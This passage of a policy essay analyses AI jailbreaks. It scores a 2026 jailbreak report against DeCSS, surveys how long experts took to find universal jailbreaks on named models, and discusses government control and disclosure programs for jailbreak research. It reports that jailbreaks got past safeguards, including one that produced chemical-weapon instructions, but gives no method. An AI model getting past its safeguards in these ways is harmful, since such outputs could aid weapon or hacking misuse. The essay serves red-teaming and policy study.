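Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria. They can then raise the resulting level, for instance if no repair is likely soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and assign level 0.

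The scale is for hacking with AI models, but the same criteria help to compare the June report with DeCSS.

| Criterion | DeCSS in late 1999 | The June 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Large: most DVD owners had no other way to decrypt a disc | None, if Anthropic's tests are right, because other models could do the same |
| Breadth | Every DVD encrypted with CSS | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
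| Ease of use | The user chose the files and the program did the rest | Hard to judge from Anthropic's account |
| Discoverability | Anyone could download it | Low at first, because the researchers' report was not public |

DeCSS does badly on all four criteria, while the June report would not get past level 0. The comparison is about control rather than danger, since the highest score for capability gain requires severe consequences and copying a film has none.

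How much a circumvention adds also depends on when it appears. People can now choose among many programs that decrypt DVDs, so DeCSS would add nothing today. Anthropic makes this point with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but one that led a model to find it now would be at level 0, because every security scanner detects it.

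Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds to existing tools is a sensible way to decide which repair to make first. But if several companies' models are equally capable and equally easy to jailbreak, each company could say that its own jailbreak adds nothing because attackers could use a competitor's model. All the jailbreaks would then get low scores, even if together they made attacks much easier. Assessors can raise a jailbreak's level when the scoring understates the real risk, but a company that grades its own product has little reason to do so.

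### How long experts need

A universal jailbreak would normally score high for breadth. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found one for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

The time needed to find ways around these safeguards varied widely. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a weakness that was already public. The later model took more than seven hours and a new method, or about 40 times as much effort.

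Later results come from different sources and tests.

| Model | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of AISI's two models | Biology | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Later of AISI's two models | Biology | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours |
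| Claude Fable 5 | Hacking | None in over 1,000 hours of a public contest |

The Decoder reported the GPT-5.5 result and added that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The GPT-5.6 result comes from OpenAI's own safety report, as summarized by the security company Penligent, which notes that the testers had far more access than an ordinary user.

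The table doesn't show that Fable 5 is hundreds of times as strong as GPT-5.5. Contestants may have less skill and information than AISI's experts, who made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short first test. Anthropic expects someone to find such a jailbreak eventually, and says it aims to make the search slow and expensive enough that Anthropic can notice it.

These figures also do not show that safeguards are improving everywhere. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives AISI results in which a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defenses.

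In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safeguards, found the same unevenness when it measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6, withstood the test, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The GPT-5.6 result applies only to this test, since AISI had already found universal jailbreaks for that model.

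An older view is that defenders can't win at all. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare jailbreaks to long-running contests in computer security. A new attack may need only a new prompt, while a defense takes substantial work and often fails against the next attack. A basic difficulty, they add, is that the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model in one stream, with no firm boundary between them. One simple phrase could override developers' instructions on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months.

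Those 22 months are a useful warning because OpenAI controlled the enforcement point throughout. A company's ability to repair a safeguard for everyone helps only if it has a repair and uses it. But the rise from 10 minutes to seven hours shows that investment can make attacks harder, which Williams-King and colleagues themselves recommend doing while better designs are developed. Classifiers also avoid part of the difficulty because they are separate systems, so an attacker has to get past them as well as the model.

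AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and some developers won't safeguard their models. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about an ability before attackers can easily use it. The buffer may be short for hacking, because open models have been catching up quickly.

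### Control over a company and control over an ability

Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude from the June order that foreigners who are cut off from American models learn not to depend on them and turn to competitors. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and advertised that it worked across borders. A Japanese laboratory promised advanced abilities "without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among the top models in 2026.

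This shows that customers had alternatives, but it is weaker evidence of the order's effects. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order affected at most when the model was released and how it was advertised. Chinese models had been gaining users on OpenRouter since 2024, and Graylin and Rosenwasser note that these models cost much less. They also say that the order locked most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70 percent of the technical staff were born abroad. But some of those engineers are presumably American citizens by now, and the order would not have covered them.

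Their prediction is still plausible. A hospital or bank abroad that lost Fable 5 for nineteen days has a reason to keep a second model ready, particularly one it can run itself. Froman expects foreign customers to choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones they control. American software companies warned of the same danger under the export rule on encryption.

Leicht argues that AI is easier to control than encryption was because it depends on data centers and investment. AI companies also need the government's goodwill, and the government needs these companies to keep its lead over other countries. Leicht adds that a state that gained control could keep it by using its own advanced AI to watch for rival projects and monitor chips, an option with no equivalent in the 1990s.

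The June order supports Leicht on the first point. The government got Fable 5 withdrawn with one letter, but it could not have removed PGP from every computer in the world that way. Later that month the government also restricted the release of GPT-5.6, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Leicht expects that no sensible developer will release a leading model again without asking first.

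Leicht and the two critics of the order are mostly describing different things. A government can easily control a company that serves a model from known buildings within its borders. It has much less control over an ability once a foreign company offers something similar or people have downloaded a model that has it. An order like the one in June therefore works best in the months when only one or two companies have the ability, but the resulting loss of customers and trust lasts longer than those months.

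Easy control also creates a risk of concentrated power, which Leicht fears partly because each intervention will probably look sensible on its own. A provider can only ever say that jailbreaks will probably be rare or slow to find, and security officials may never find that good enough. Leicht would rather see Congress pass a law soon and give outside evaluators a formal role, so that people outside the government also have the knowledge needed to judge a model.

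### Who may test the safeguards

Outsiders found the weakness that led to the June order, but outsiders often have no safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training program. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI replied only with an automated email.

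Trying to get a harmful answer from a model usually breaks the provider's terms of use, even if the person intends to report it. Many companies promise not to pursue people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but they often don't extend that promise to jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that produce answers about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the weakness.

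Felten's team had turned down the music industry's prize money over a similar condition. Secrecy is easier to justify for jailbreaks, because publishing one that works could help someone build a weapon before the provider blocks it, whereas publishing a watermark's weaknesses let people copy songs. That is a reason to delay publication, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to secrecy with no end date. A researcher who finds that a jailbreak works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies.

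After the June order, Anthropic opened a program with less restrictive terms for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing, and Anthropic has not extended the same terms to jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the size of the risk, determined which program became open.

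They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, warn every affected company and allow publication after a fixed time. A center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for software flaws since 1988. Google doubts that this approach suits jailbreaks, because repairing them takes long-term work by many kinds of specialists. But Anthropic trained the new classifier for Fable 5 in under three weeks, which suggests that companies can at least block a particular technique more quickly.

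American copyright law offers testers little help. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the US Copyright Office's advice, refused to create an exemption from section 1201's ban on circumvention for research on bias and other harmful output in AI models. The office accepted that the research was important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online platforms, not from section 1201. It suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

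An exemption would help less with a served model because the provider enforces the restrictions on its own computers. Someone with an exemption for DVDs can use it at home with their own disc and player, but someone with an exemption for a served model would still need an account, which the provider could close. The next regular round of exemptions is due in 2027, but even a favorable ruling would not oblige a company to let anyone test its model.
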